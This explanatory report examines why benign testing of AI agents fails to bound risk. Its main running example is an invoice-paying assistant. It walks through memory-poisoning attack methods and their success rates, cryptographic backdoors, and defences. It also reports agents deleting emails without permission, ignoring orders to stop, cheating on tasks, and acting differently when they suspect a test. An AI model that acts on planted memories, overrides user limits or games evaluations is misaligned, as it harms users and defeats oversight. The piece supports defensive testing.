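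The gate cannot check a fact that it never identified as a premise, and it missed more premises on unfamiliar material. It found all the critical premises for familiar tools, but between 92.45% and 95.91% under the other three conditions. The decline came from the rules, which by themselves found every critical premise for familiar tools but only 12.58% for unseen ones, leaving the language model to find nearly all the rest. The few premises that the gate still missed were enough to let through 24 harmful actions in the unseen subject area.

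On AppWorld, the gate still prevented a good deal of harm. Without it, 36 of the 190 cases ended in a harmful action. But the agent completed 28.0% of its tasks with the gate and 35.5% without it, and the gate approved only 70.53% of safe actions. Wang and colleagues transferred to AppWorld only the part of the gate that weighs checks against losses, after adjusting its estimates on separate AppWorld tasks. The result is weak evidence about how the complete gate would perform in a new environment, and it doesn't show what would happen without the adjustment.

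The researchers describe the software as "not a production safety certification". Their simulators score only preprogrammed harms, which exclude reputational damage and delayed effects.

### Records that have gone out of date

AMV-Guard looks for fresh evidence outside the agent's memory, but often the evidence that a record is out of date is already in memory and the agent fails to use it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests for this failure with 400 scenarios in which a later remark overturns an earlier one without contradicting it. For example, a user who cycles to work every day mentions months later that he has broken his leg. The assistant should no longer plan a commute by bike, even though nobody has told it to forget about the cycling.

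The researchers asked three kinds of question about each scenario. The first was whether the old fact still held. The second was worded as if the old fact were still true, such as a request for a bicycle maintenance plan because the user rides every day. The third was an ordinary request whose right answer depended on the change, such as a request for a commuting plan. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 55.2% of all questions correctly, and GPT-5.4 answered 15.7%.

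Gemini 3.1 Pro was much less accurate when the question assumed the outdated fact than when the question was direct. When both remarks concerned the same fact, such as where the user lives, accuracy fell from 92% to 30%. When the later remark changed one fact and thereby undermined another, as the broken leg does, accuracy fell from 69% to 14%.

Chao and colleagues call the questions with a false assumption "adversarial", but these scenarios involve no attacker. People often make such assumptions. A manager who tells the invoice assistant to pay a supplier "to the usual account" assumes that the account still exists. If the supplier's last letter mentioned its takeover by another company, a careful clerk would ask before paying. The firm's 1,000 test invoices contain letters that announce a change of bank outright, so they don't test whether the assistant would ask.

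Better retrieval alone would not solve the problem. Chao and colleagues found that one memory system, LightMem, retrieved the new evidence for 77.5% of the questions with a false assumption but still got 99% of those wrong. When a new remark arrived, the old one was among the three most similar records in 60.5% of cases, but the system marked only 3.3% of these old records as needing an update. Both versions then stayed in the store, and the old one usually ranked first for the questions with a false assumption.

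The researchers built a memory system that checks each new record as it arrives and decides which older ones it makes invalid. With the same underlying model, this raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. Most of the gain came from direct questions and false assumptions. On ordinary requests, which are closest to what an agent does when it acts, the new system scored only 32% when the two remarks concerned the same fact and 43% when one change undermined another.

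An update also shouldn't simply erase the old record. *PACMI* (2026), which proposes another way of managing outdated memories, points out that they can remain valid as history. The firm may need a supplier's old account number to trace a payment it made in March, even though the assistant must not use that number for new payments.

STALE tests answers in conversation, so its error rates don't measure how often agents act harmfully. But they suggest that a benign test of an agent with memory should include unannounced changes, which an agent may miss even if it handles explicit corrections well.

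### Growing histories

Memory can also become riskier even when every record is accurate. An assistant at a medical practice might retrieve one patient's notes while answering another patient with the same illness, and copy private details into the reply. Such notes will match requests more often as the assistant deals with more patients.

This effect is surprisingly hard to measure. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email agent on 1,867 messages from a mailbox at Enron, an energy company then close to collapse. Violations, such as leaks of confidential information, accumulated as the agent worked through the mail. They also accumulated for an agent without any memory, because the messages had become more frequent and more sensitive. A chart of violations over time therefore cannot separate the effect of memory from that of the mail.

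To separate them, the researchers saved a copy of the agent's memory after every 200 interactions and gave the agent the same 40 requests with each copy, without letting it store anything new. They also gave each request to the same model with no memory. They counted a violation as memory-induced only if the answer was unsafe with memory and safe without it, and the unsafe content matched something the agent had retrieved.

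Rates generally rose as the history grew. In two simulated offices (a medical practice and a university registrar, with about 4,000 messages each), rates reached roughly 0.3 to 0.5 for memory systems that search the whole history by meaning. They stayed flat for a system that favours recent messages, often at 0.1 to 0.2. Shuffling the history did not remove the upward trend, so the main cause seems to be the amount of stored material.

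Systems that often retrieved summaries tended to do worse than those that retrieved the original text. In one example, one email told an employee to expect £15,000 in severance pay, and another told a second employee to expect £25,000. The memory system condensed these into a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000, a figure that appears in neither email.

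These rates are too high to use as estimates of harm in real offices. The researchers chose requests that had already caused a violation in a trial run, and the language model that judged the answers was too strict. Human reviewers checked a sample of its labels and agreed with only 81 of the 161 memory-induced violations. Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that such mistakes raise all the rates equally and so cannot produce a false trend, which is plausible for most of the mistakes. But 16% of the disagreements arose when the judge mistook a person's own data for someone else's. That error could become more common as histories grow, because a longer history contains more of the person's own data to retrieve.

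A second experiment avoids this problem because it needs no judge. The researchers planted unique strings in files of passwords and other credentials, then checked whether the strings appeared in the agent's answers, files or logs. The agents ran on OpenClaw and SecLaw, two platforms that let an agent work directly on the user's computer. In each of 20 tests, the agent followed a note it had written earlier about a routine task. Beforehand, the researchers filled its memory with up to 20,000 tokens (roughly 15,000 words) of harmless, unrelated developer conversations.

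The agents exposed credentials more often with longer memories in all seven combinations of model and platform. They never pointed out that anything was wrong. The agreement across combinations is more informative than any one rate, because GPT-5.4's rates of 0.10 on OpenClaw and 0.30 on SecLaw differ by only four tests if each test ran once.

None of this required a poisoned record, and a test of a newly installed agent would have missed it. The firm could use the same method by running its 1,000 invoices against copies of the assistant's memory from January, June and December. If wrong payments appeared only with the later copies, the change in memory would be the likely cause, because the invoices and the model would not have changed.

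### Instructions lost in a summary

Developers call it compaction when an agent's history is summarized because a long session is approaching the limit of what the model can take in at once. The summary can leave out an instruction from that history.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails in her inbox to delete or archive, but to do nothing until she told it to. The agent started deleting emails anyway and ignored several written orders to stop. In an explanation quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, Yue said the arrangement had worked well on a small "toy inbox", but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost her original instruction.

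The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes an attempt to delete them. The cause is also uncertain. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue had earlier removed instructions that told the agent to be proactive, and thought she might have missed one. If her main explanation is right, the agent had passed her benign test in an inbox too small to trigger the step that later failed.

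An experiment modelled on the incident supports that explanation. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a simulated inbox and much the same instruction. Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing without permission in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, it received a message that prompted it to continue but did not authorise any deletion, and it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions. In 28 of those 30, the instruction was missing from the summary.

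Only 25 of the 100 summaries kept the instruction. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the instruction was lost (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where it was kept (8%). The sessions are not fully independent, because they combine 20 random seeds with five ways of telling the agent to continue. But *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) found a similar pattern across seven models. Agents broke a rule in 38% of episodes when the summary had dropped it and in none when the summary had kept it.

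Ordinary benchmarks can easily miss this failure. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) varied how early compaction began while agents worked on long programming and research tasks. The timing made little difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. An agent can recover its progress by rereading its own files and finish the work, but a rule about what it must not do may exist only in the conversation, in which case rereading the files won't restore it.

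In one of their tasks, Salle and colleagues had agents rebuild a program under three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out about one rule and the tenth about two, although the summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73. They could not show that losing the rules caused the cheating, because the agents that cheated had started before the first summary.

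They also examined 44 real programming sessions with human users. The summaries lost 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. Overall, 81% of the users' instructions survived, compared with an average of 17% in *Lost in Context Compaction*. The 17% figure comes mostly from smaller models summarizing very long histories in which the user had given the instruction once, at the start. The 81% figure includes many instructions about the product itself, which summaries tend to keep.

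*Lost in Context Compaction* describes a fairly simple remedy in which software extracts such instructions, stores them separately and attaches them to each new summary. More than 90% of the instructions then survived. An agent may still not follow an instruction that has been kept, as the two deletions with the instruction still in view show. The firm would do better to enforce a rule such as "never pay a new account without a phone call" with a gate outside the model, where no summary can remove it. It should also test the assistant in sessions long enough to trigger compaction several times.

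### Models that recognise a test

Even if a firm matches the age of its records, the length of its sessions and the choice of tools to real use, the model may still recognise that it is in a test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark that measures this ability, explains that this can make a model seem safer or less safe than it is in real use. A model might behave well because it is being watched, or badly because it infers that nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

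*SayDo* (2026) tests models on hazardous tasks, including controlling a simulated robot. Where the researchers could read a model's reasoning, it contained a suspicion of being tested in 19% of episodes with a single question and answer, and in 6% of episodes where the model controlled the robot step by step. Most of the episodes containing this suspicion came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which acted unsafely in 24% of its episodes with the suspicion and 39% of its other episodes.

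If the suspicion itself caused that difference, it would bias the test. For example, if it arose in half of the test episodes and never in real use, a true rate of 39% would appear as about 32%. But the difference may have another cause, since the scenes that look most like a test may also be the ones where the danger is most obvious. *SayDo* reports no systematic effect of suspicion on what the models did. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was probably in a test and that refusing might be the correct answer, then concluded that the testers wanted it to carry out the task, and did so.

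The size of the effect varies across other experiments. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that link models' stated suspicion of being tested to more refusals and inflated safety scores. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews experiments that change a model's awareness directly. In some, changing awareness altered safety-related behaviour, but the direction differed between models. In another, adding or removing statements of suspicion in the reasoning of openly available models had at most a small effect on their answers.

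If a model never says it suspects a test, that is only weak evidence that it hasn't recognised one. *SayDo* found no stated suspicion in the reasoning summaries of Claude Fable 5.2, but a summary can leave things out, and the GPT models showed their reasoning too rarely to support a firm conclusion. The invoice assistant might notice that its payment system never sends a receipt but not mention it. The firm can make the assistant less likely to recognise the test by making the copy of the payment system respond exactly as the real one does.

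Sometimes the problem is serious enough that testers report no result. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) both describe an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a model. The evaluator considered its own tests unreliable because the model so often said it suspected it was being tested.

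## Why an average over ordinary inputs does not bound the risk from an attacker

Suppose the firm's test invoices match its real business, the assistant's memory is as old and as full as it will be in use, and the assistant shows no sign of recognising the test. The firm then has a good estimate of how often the assistant pays the wrong account when nobody interferes, but it still knows almost nothing about what happens when a forger writes to the assistant.

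Let h(x) be the probability that the assistant does harm when it receives the input x. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A benign test estimates the average of h over ordinary inputs, with each input weighted by how often it occurs.
2. An attacker doesn't draw from that mix. He picks an input from the set he is able to send, so only the largest value of h in that set limits his chance of success.
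3. An input that is rare enough in ordinary use can have a value of h close to 1 and hardly change the average.
4. A low average therefore puts no limit on the attacker's chance of success.

If D is the operational profile and A is the set of inputs the attacker can send, the test estimates the quantity on the left, and the firm needs to know the one on the right:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[h(x)] \qquad\qquad \max_{x\in A} h(x)$$

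Suppose the assistant accepts any change of bank if the letter quotes the supplier's latest invoice number. Real suppliers routinely quote it, so the assistant makes no mistakes in the test. But anyone else who has seen that invoice can quote the number too, and the assistant will accept their fraudulent change every time.

The second premise is the easiest to dispute, because few attackers find the worst possible input, and an unskilled one may fall far short of it. How close an attacker gets depends on what they know and how often they can try, and a benign test gives no information about either.

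### The bound that does carry over

One limit does follow from a benign test. Ordinary mail sometimes resembles an attack by accident, for example when a supplier's clerk mistypes the new account number in a letter. Harm from such attack-like inputs is part of all harm, so

$$P(\text{harm}) \ge P(\text{harm} \mid \text{attack-like}) \times P(\text{attack-like})$$

and dividing both sides gives

$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{attack-like}) \le \frac{P(\text{harm})}{P(\text{attack-like})}$$

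The firm's upper bound on the probability of harm is 0.3%. If 1% of its test invoices had come with a false notice, the assistant might still fall for 30% of such notices. Counting them directly gives much the same answer, since ten false notices handled without a mistake give an upper bound of 26%. The bound gets weaker as false notices become rarer:

| Share of test invoices with a false notice | Harm rate on such invoices that a 0.3% bound still allows | Clean tests needed to bring that rate down to 30% |
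|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 3% | 100 |
| 1 in 100 | 30% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100% | 1 million |

In the last row, the division gives 300, which is useless as a limit because a probability cannot exceed 1. The firm would take more than eight years to handle a million invoices. In the test the firm actually ran, every letter was genuine, so the divisor is zero.

Even the 30% is only an average over the false notices in the test. The assistant could have this average and still fail every time on any one kind of notice that makes up less than 30% of them. A forger would send a well-written letter with a real account number, which might be one in a thousand of the false notices.

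### Ten agents with clean and poisoned memories

*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured ordinary performance and performance under attack on the same tasks. Each of its 1,227 cases has an ordinary history, a hostile addition to memory and a later task whose answer depends on what the agent remembers. Ten agents did each task five times with the hostile addition and five times without it.

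The attacker in these cases can only get text to the agent through a user's message, a tool's output or a message from another agent. He has no direct access to the model, its standing instructions or the memory database. He tries to change a fact, a preference, an instruction or the recorded state of a task. The researchers used three kinds of memory: one stored passages of text intact, one extracted separate facts, and one kept notes in layers of summaries.

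Each case had a clean and a poisoned answer, both specified in advance. Clean accuracy, the share of clean runs in which the agent gave the clean answer, ranged from 91% to 97%. The behavioural corruption rate, the share of poisoned runs in which the response matched the attacker's target, ranged from 55% to 67%. A developer who had seen only the clean runs would have had no reason to expect a corruption rate this high.

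Attacks were more successful when the harm was harder to see in any single record. One openly false record shifted 45% of responses, and several records that looked harmless separately but misled the agent together shifted 52%. Records that lay dormant until a particular task came up shifted 77%. An example is an instruction to blind-copy an outside address on the month-end financial report. An agent with that instruction in memory may behave normally on every other task, so a benign test could miss the instruction even after the attack. In Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can "Poison" Their Memories*, a researcher describes 2,614 simulated attacks in which some poisoned agents also looked normal until late in the interaction.

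The 55% to 67% figures don't predict what would happen in a real office. Gao and colleagues had people review the cases and checked, among other things, that an agent could write the hostile text to memory and that the poisoned answer was clearly different from the clean one. These checks make the measurement fair but exclude many attacks that would have failed. The researchers also scored the agents' responses, not completed actions, so a gate might still have stopped some of the harm.

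In another respect, the figures may be too low. The researchers fixed the attacks in advance, so each rate is itself an average over the attacks they wrote. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) measured how much an attacker gains by improving the wording of an attack. They added one hostile instruction to one tool result, then let an agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna carry on with ordinary tasks. With the original wording, the agent pursued the attacker's goal in at least one later session in 15% to 46% of runs, depending on which of five memory systems it used. After another model rewrote the instruction several times, guided by trial runs in a separate environment, the range rose to 30% to 71%. With one of the memory systems, Letta, the rate tripled from 17% to 51% for the same agent and tasks.

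### Backdoors that testing cannot find

Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a varied set of test inputs can miss the dangerous one, no matter how large the set is. They consider a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever an input contains a secret trigger.

The construction uses digital signatures. Only someone with a secret key can compute a valid signature for a message, but anyone can check it. A dishonest company that trains a classifier, say for loan applications, builds such a check into it. If minor details of an application form a valid signature of the rest, the classifier approves the loan. Otherwise it works as usual. A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to see any difference, which is practically impossible if the signature scheme is sound.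 The share of attack-like inputs in the bound above is therefore practically zero for any test the tester could run.

That result applies to testers who can only submit inputs and look at outputs. Another applies to testers who can also inspect the classifier's design, weights and training data. In that case, the dishonest trainer uses the prescribed data and algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this second result only for certain algorithms that learn from randomly generated features of the data.

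Both results assume that the person who trains the model is malicious and that standard cryptography is secure. A forger who writes to the invoice assistant doesn't control its training, so neither result applies to his letters. The results matter more to a firm that buys an assistant from a vendor it has no reason to trust. Such a vendor could put a signature check into the software around the language model. No amount of testing from outside would reveal the check, though someone who could read the code might find it easily. The proof about random features doesn't establish whether a vendor could hide a backdoor in a language model from people who can inspect the weights.

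An attacker who can only slip mislabelled examples into the training data is in a weaker position. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, points out that the model has to learn the trigger rule from those examples. A defender with equally many examples of inputs that do and don't set off the backdoor can repeat the training and learn the rule too. But the proof assumes the defender already has known triggers, and a test on ordinary inputs is unlikely to turn up any.

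A poisoned memory is usually easier to examine than a model, because people can read the records. The firm could compare every stored account number with its signed contracts and find a false one that thousands of test payments would not have revealed. An instruction spread over several harmless-looking records would be harder to spot.

### The objection that attacks are rare

The firm's finance director might reply that all of this concerns the worst case, while the firm has to live with the average. Suppose that forgers target one payment in 10,000 and succeed half the time. This adds

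$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \times 0.5 = 0.00005$$

or 0.005 percentage points, to the rate of wrong payments. At 10,000 payments a month, the firm would lose one payment to a forger every two months, while its benign test leaves room for up to 30 ordinary mistakes every month. If both assumptions hold and every wrong payment costs the same, the director is right.

But a forger goes after the large payments. If the average invoice is for $2,000 and he chooses one for $400,000, the expected loss to forgers is $200,000 a month, while thirty ordinary mistakes would cost $60,000. Real attackers also select their targets this way. Expert Insights' *TrapDoor Crypto Stealer Targets AI Developers in Coordinated Campaign* (2026) describes malicious software packages with names that would appeal to cryptocurrency and AI developers. These packages collected crypto wallets and cloud account keys.

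The director also assumes, wrongly, that the frequency of attacks doesn't depend on how well they work. Unlike a supplier's typing mistakes, forged letters become more frequent after one causes a wrong payment, because the forger will send more like it. If many firms use the same assistant, the letter may work on all of them. If attacks rose to one payment in 100, they would add 0.5 percentage points to the rate of wrong payments, which alone exceeds the 0.3% bound.

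When an agent has stored memory, a single attack can also have several chances to succeed. In one experiment, Yang and colleagues filled the agent's memory with about 50 ordinary conversations before the attack. With the Memora memory system, the agent pursued the attacker's goal in only 5% of later tasks, but it did so at least once in 45% of runs. An estimate based on the share of payments under attack should therefore include every later payment that a poisoned record might affect.

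Attackers also respond to defences. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes automated tools that can find and exploit simple weaknesses and change tactics depending on how the target responds, though it covers general break-ins, not attacks on agents' memories. The frequency of attacks can also change quickly. The same article reports that Google counted 22 exploits of previously unknown software flaws in August 2026, compared with an average of 8 a month in 2025.

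The director's argument is stronger if something other than the assistant limits the damage. If the bank refused to send more than $1,000 to any new account, one attack a month with a 50% chance of success would cost the firm at most $500 a month on average, and 100 such attacks would cost at most $50,000. The firm could then tolerate considerable uncertainty about the number of forgers. A benign test adds no support to this argument, which depends on the bank's limit.

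### Memory poisoning in real use

Public evidence from 2026 doesn't show whether one attack in 10,000 payments is realistic, because it consists of individual cases and counts of attempts. In the clearest count, researchers at Microsoft (2026) found 50 different prompts from 31 companies over 60 days that tried to plant a recommendation in the memory of people's AI assistants. Typically, a web page offered a "Summarize with AI" button that opened the visitor's assistant with a ready-made request to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source.

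All 31 were real businesses, and some of the code came from freely available tools. Microsoft counted attempts and doesn't report how many succeeded, but it notes that their effect varied between assistants and over time. Still, the method is cheap enough for marketing departments to use, so cost is unlikely to stop criminals from trying it.

There is less evidence of criminal use. O'Flaherty (2026), in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, cites the head of threat intelligence at the security firm Conscia, who said in November that attackers were not yet using the technique broadly and that most demonstrations came from researchers. Some of those demonstrations were also easier than real attacks would be. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* notes that one well-known attack achieved its high success rates under idealised conditions.

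Criminals already use a closely related method. Coding agents read configuration files that contain standing instructions for a project, and anyone who can change such a file can influence every later session. The TrapDoor packages planted altered versions of these files. According to Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks*, a suspected North Korean group changed a coding agent's configuration files at cryptocurrency firms so that starting the agent could download malicious software. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* describes self-spreading malware that exploited similar files. People often write these files, whereas an agent writes its own memories, but in both cases the agent relies on old text whose origin it may not check.

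Larger surveys don't supply the missing rate either. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports a security company's study of 542,207 software components. Among the servers connecting agents to tools that the company had flagged as suspicious, 22% contained hostile instructions or tampered tool descriptions. Because this figure covers only flagged servers, it can't be used as the share of all servers that are hostile.

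The firm can reasonably conclude that, as far as anyone could tell, criminals rarely poisoned agents' memories in 2026. The assumption that such attacks will stay rare for the whole life of a payment system is much harder to justify, especially once criminals learn that the assistant can move money.

### Whether good benign scores predict robustness

The results of Gao and colleagues don't support the hope that careful engineering improves everything at once, making the agent with the best benign score also the hardest to attack. Of the ten agents, GPT-5 had both the highest clean accuracy (97.1%) and the highest corruption rate (66.9%). Across all ten, the correlation between the two measures is +0.36, so agents with better clean scores tended to be slightly easier to corrupt. But with so few agents, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.35 to +0.81, so the true correlation could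 be negative or positive.

A memory system's usefulness and its vulnerability to poisoning might plausibly rise together, because an agent that is good at finding and using its records will also be good at finding and using a false one. In the experiment with 50 earlier conversations, the two memory systems with the best recall of those conversations, A-MEM and Memora, also had the highest shares of runs in which the attacker achieved their goal at least once (31% and 45%). But Graphiti, which came third for recall and completed the most tasks, had a share of only 13%, which suggests that a useful memory doesn't have to be easy to poison. The evidence for a link is a hint at most, because Yang and colleagues tested only five systems and measured recall after the attack.

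The comparison of defences is more informative, because the agents and the tasks stay the same. These are averages over the ten agents of Gao and colleagues:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Responses shifted by poisoned memory |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4% | 62.6% |
| Prefer records from reliable sources | 94.0% | 52.4% |
| Check new records for consistency before storing them | 93.7% | 20.1% |
| Several defences combined | 93.8% | 10.7% |
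| Reject text that a language model finds improbable | 61.3% | 58.6% |

A firm that chose by clean accuracy alone would use no defence. The combined defences cut the corruption rate by more than 50 percentage points but lower clean accuracy by only 0.6 points, less than the standard deviation between repeated runs for any of the ten agents. A benign test is enough to reject the filter in the last row, because it badly degrades performance on ordinary tasks. To choose between the other four, the firm has to test them with attacks, preferably ones designed for each defence, since the attacks that produced the 10.7% were not designed for any particular defence.

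## How an attacker's input passes through memory into an action

An attack on stored memory has to get through several stages, and a defence can stop it at any of them. Suppose a forger's letter with a false account number arrives in the invoice assistant's mailbox. For the attack to succeed, the assistant has to store the number, keep it until the supplier's next bill arrives, retrieve it then, and pay the money into that account.

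Say the assistant stores the number from 90% of such letters. When the bills come, its search returns 60% of the stored numbers, and the assistant uses half of the numbers that it finds. Of 100 letters, 27 then lead to a payment:

$$0.9 \times 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.27$$

Multiplying the rates works only if each rate is measured on the cases that passed the previous stage. If the 50% meant that the assistant paid on 50 of all 100 letters, the end-to-end rate would be 50%. A reader who sees "90% attack success" therefore needs to know which stage the figure describes and which cases it is a percentage of. Researchers define attack success differently. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack as successful once the hostile instruction is in memory. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026)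 counts full success only when the agent's behaviour changes, and checks retrieval to find out where an attack failed.

### Getting into memory

An attacker can use any text the agent reads, including user messages, web pages, documents, tool results and messages from other agents. Whether the text ends up in memory depends partly on how the agent decides what to keep. Dash and colleagues distinguish four routes into memory. The agent may obey an explicit instruction to remember something, follow a standing policy to save whatever seems relevant, carry text over when it condenses a long session, or turn a finished task into a procedure for later use.

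They tested these routes on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running on the same underlying model. Hermes stored the hostile instruction in 66.67% of cases and OpenClaw in 34.25%. The gap was widest for false statements that looked like ordinary facts and contained no instruction to remember them. Hermes stored 64.50% of these and OpenClaw 8.33%. The researchers attributed the difference to Hermes's looser policy on what to save, which is also meant to make it more useful on long tasks.

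Whether a false record gets stored also depends on the model. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) studied an attacker who controls only a document that the user gives to an assistant, can't see the user's saved memory, and takes no part in later conversations. When the models managed their own memory, GPT-5.4 stored the attacker's false record in 97% of the cases that aimed at a later action, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6.5%. The rate also varied with the attack and the surrounding software. An earlier attack with the same goals got its records into GPT-5.4's memory in only 3% of cases, and GPT-5.5's rate fell from 91.5% to 46.5% when a separate program decided what to save.

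Defences at this stage either look for hostile text as it arrives or make the agent more selective. Dash and colleagues tested four detectors built to find hostile instructions. The best of them, used as supplied, raised a false alarm on 1% of harmless texts. It caught 84% of the attacks that contained explicit commands or similar signs, but only 42.5% of those that looked like normal facts or past experience. A forged letter that only states a new account number would belong to the second group.

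Instructions to the model can work well until the attacker adapts to them. Pulipaka and colleagues used software to refine instructions telling the model not to store anything solely on the authority of an outside document. The instructions cut Kimi K2.6's write rate for records about a user's preferences and beliefs from 95.0% to 6.2%. When the researchers reran their attack design process with access to the prompt containing these instructions, the rate rose to 64.6%.

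In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested a filter that scored the trustworthiness of each new memory record, partly using a model's judgement. With GPT-4o-mini as the model, the filter rejected all 23 candidates, including harmless ones. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 records, all with a perfect score, though 54 were hostile. The GPT-4o-mini filter would look excellent in a test that counted only attacks, even though it leaves the agent with no memory.

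### Lasting until the right task comes up

A stored record can change before anyone uses it. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives an example close to the firm's business. An attacker adds a payment instruction to a supplier's onboarding document and describes it as valid only until June 30. The agent stores the payment details but drops the date. On July 13 it treats the instruction as a standing rule and sends a payment to an obsolete account. Rewriting can therefore help the attacker, although it may just as well garble a hostile record until it is useless.

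Hostile content can also spread from the original record to others. Yang and colleagues trace this by comparing the memory store before and after the attack and marking the entries that contain hostile content. They say the original has persisted if a later search returns a marked entry, and that the content has propagated if the search returns an entry the agent wrote or rewrote afterwards. The invoice assistant, for example, might pay the false account and then store a second record that describes the payment as routine. Deleting the record made from the letter would leave that second record in memory.

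An agent is much more likely to retrieve the false record when its task is on the same subject. Pulipaka and colleagues gave agents later tasks, some related to the false record and others unrelated, and had a separate model choose which memories to retrieve. That model chose the false record in 94% to 98% of the related tasks that called for action, and in 13% to 18% of the unrelated ones.

Some agents have hardly any retrieval stage that could keep a hostile record out of a session. Hermes copies its stored memory into the model's instructions at the start of each session, whereas OpenClaw searches its memory only when the agent decides to. Dash and colleagues found that a hostile record, once stored, affected the next related session in 64.70% of cases on Hermes and 17.40% on OpenClaw. Multiplying these rates by the storage rates for each kind of attack and averaging the results gives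 about 43% for Hermes and 5% for OpenClaw. Hermes was therefore eight times as likely to store a hostile record and later act on it, though only twice as likely to store one.

These figures come from one model, GPT-OSS-120B. For email, chat and web pages, the researchers gave the agent the hostile text in a block labelled as untrusted, instead of having it retrieve the text through a tool. An agent that fetches its own email may receive such text without that label.

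A defence can screen records both when they are saved to memory and when they are retrieved. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) combines a policy on what to save with a check at retrieval, and reports that together they greatly reduced the success of the attack they were designed to stop. Unlike a check at saving, a check at retrieval can take the current task into account. An account number in memory is harmless while the assistant answers a question about opening hours, and needs checking only when the assistant is about to transfer money.

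### Turning a memory into an action

Chen and colleagues followed the same hostile content all the way from storage to damage. They wrote 310 cases and ran each one on 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. A case counted as a completed attack only if a record in a simulated outside service, such as a mail server, showed the harmful result. The agent's own account of what it had done was not enough. On average across the 24 combinations, the cases thinned out as follows:

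| Stage reached | Share of all cases | Share of cases that reached the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| The agent writes to memory | 91.1% | |
| The hostile content is in the store | 84.2% | 92% |
| The agent recalls it in a later task | 76.1% | 90% |
| The agent adopts it | 53.7% | 71% |
| The harmful result occurs | 50.3% | 94% |

Attacks failed most often when the agent decided whether to follow what it had recalled. When it did follow it, harm nearly always resulted, because there was no further check between that decision and the action, which is where a gate would operate.

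The 50.3% is high partly because the test setup ensured that the hostile content reached the agent and included later tasks that gave it a natural reason to recall the content. In some cases the content arrived as a direct instruction from a user, which an agent has little reason to distrust. The figure therefore describes what happens once an attacker has got that far, but does not measure how often attackers do.

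Pulipaka and colleagues found a wider range. A document containing their attack led to the intended action in 3% to 66% of cases, depending on the model, when the later task was close to the attacker's goal, and in 0% to 5% when the task was unrelated. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted the attack almost entirely at the first stage. Once given a false record, it acted on that record in 60% of related tasks. A firm that switched to the model because of its low overall rate, and then imported an old memory store that already contained false records, would lose most of the protection.

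For GPT-5.4, the separate rates for writing, retrieval and use multiply to 79%, but the highest end-to-end rate reported for any model on these tasks is 66%. This is probably because the researchers tested the later stages separately, without requiring each model to have stored the records itself. They had good reason to do so, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 had stored only 15 of the records intended to influence actions. But a model may not act most readily on the records it stores most readily, in which case the product of the separate rates only approximates the end-to-end rate.

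The distinction between close and unrelated tasks is a bad sign for the invoice assistant. A forger who plants a supplier's account number knows that the supplier will send another bill, and roughly when, whereas an attacker who plants a false preference in a general assistant has to hope that the subject comes up.

The researchers also tried some of their attacks by hand on publicly available assistants. ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each stored the false record in memory in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi K2.6 did so in 22 of 25. The researchers chose attacks that had already succeeded in their experiments, which explains Claude Sonnet 4.6's high rate here and means these figures don't estimate how often an attack works. They checked only whether the assistant stored the record, not whether it later acted on it, but the results do show that the weakness exists outside the laboratory.

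### Repair after an attack

A firm that discovers a forged record will want to remove it without losing the genuine ones. Chen and colleagues tested this too, by asking the agent to clean up copies of the poisoned memory without telling it which record was false. The agent removed or neutralised the hostile content in 86.3% of cases, but kept all the required harmless records in only 62.5%. It did both in 56.1%. For the invoice assistant, a failed repair might delete the correct account numbers of three other suppliers along with the forged one.

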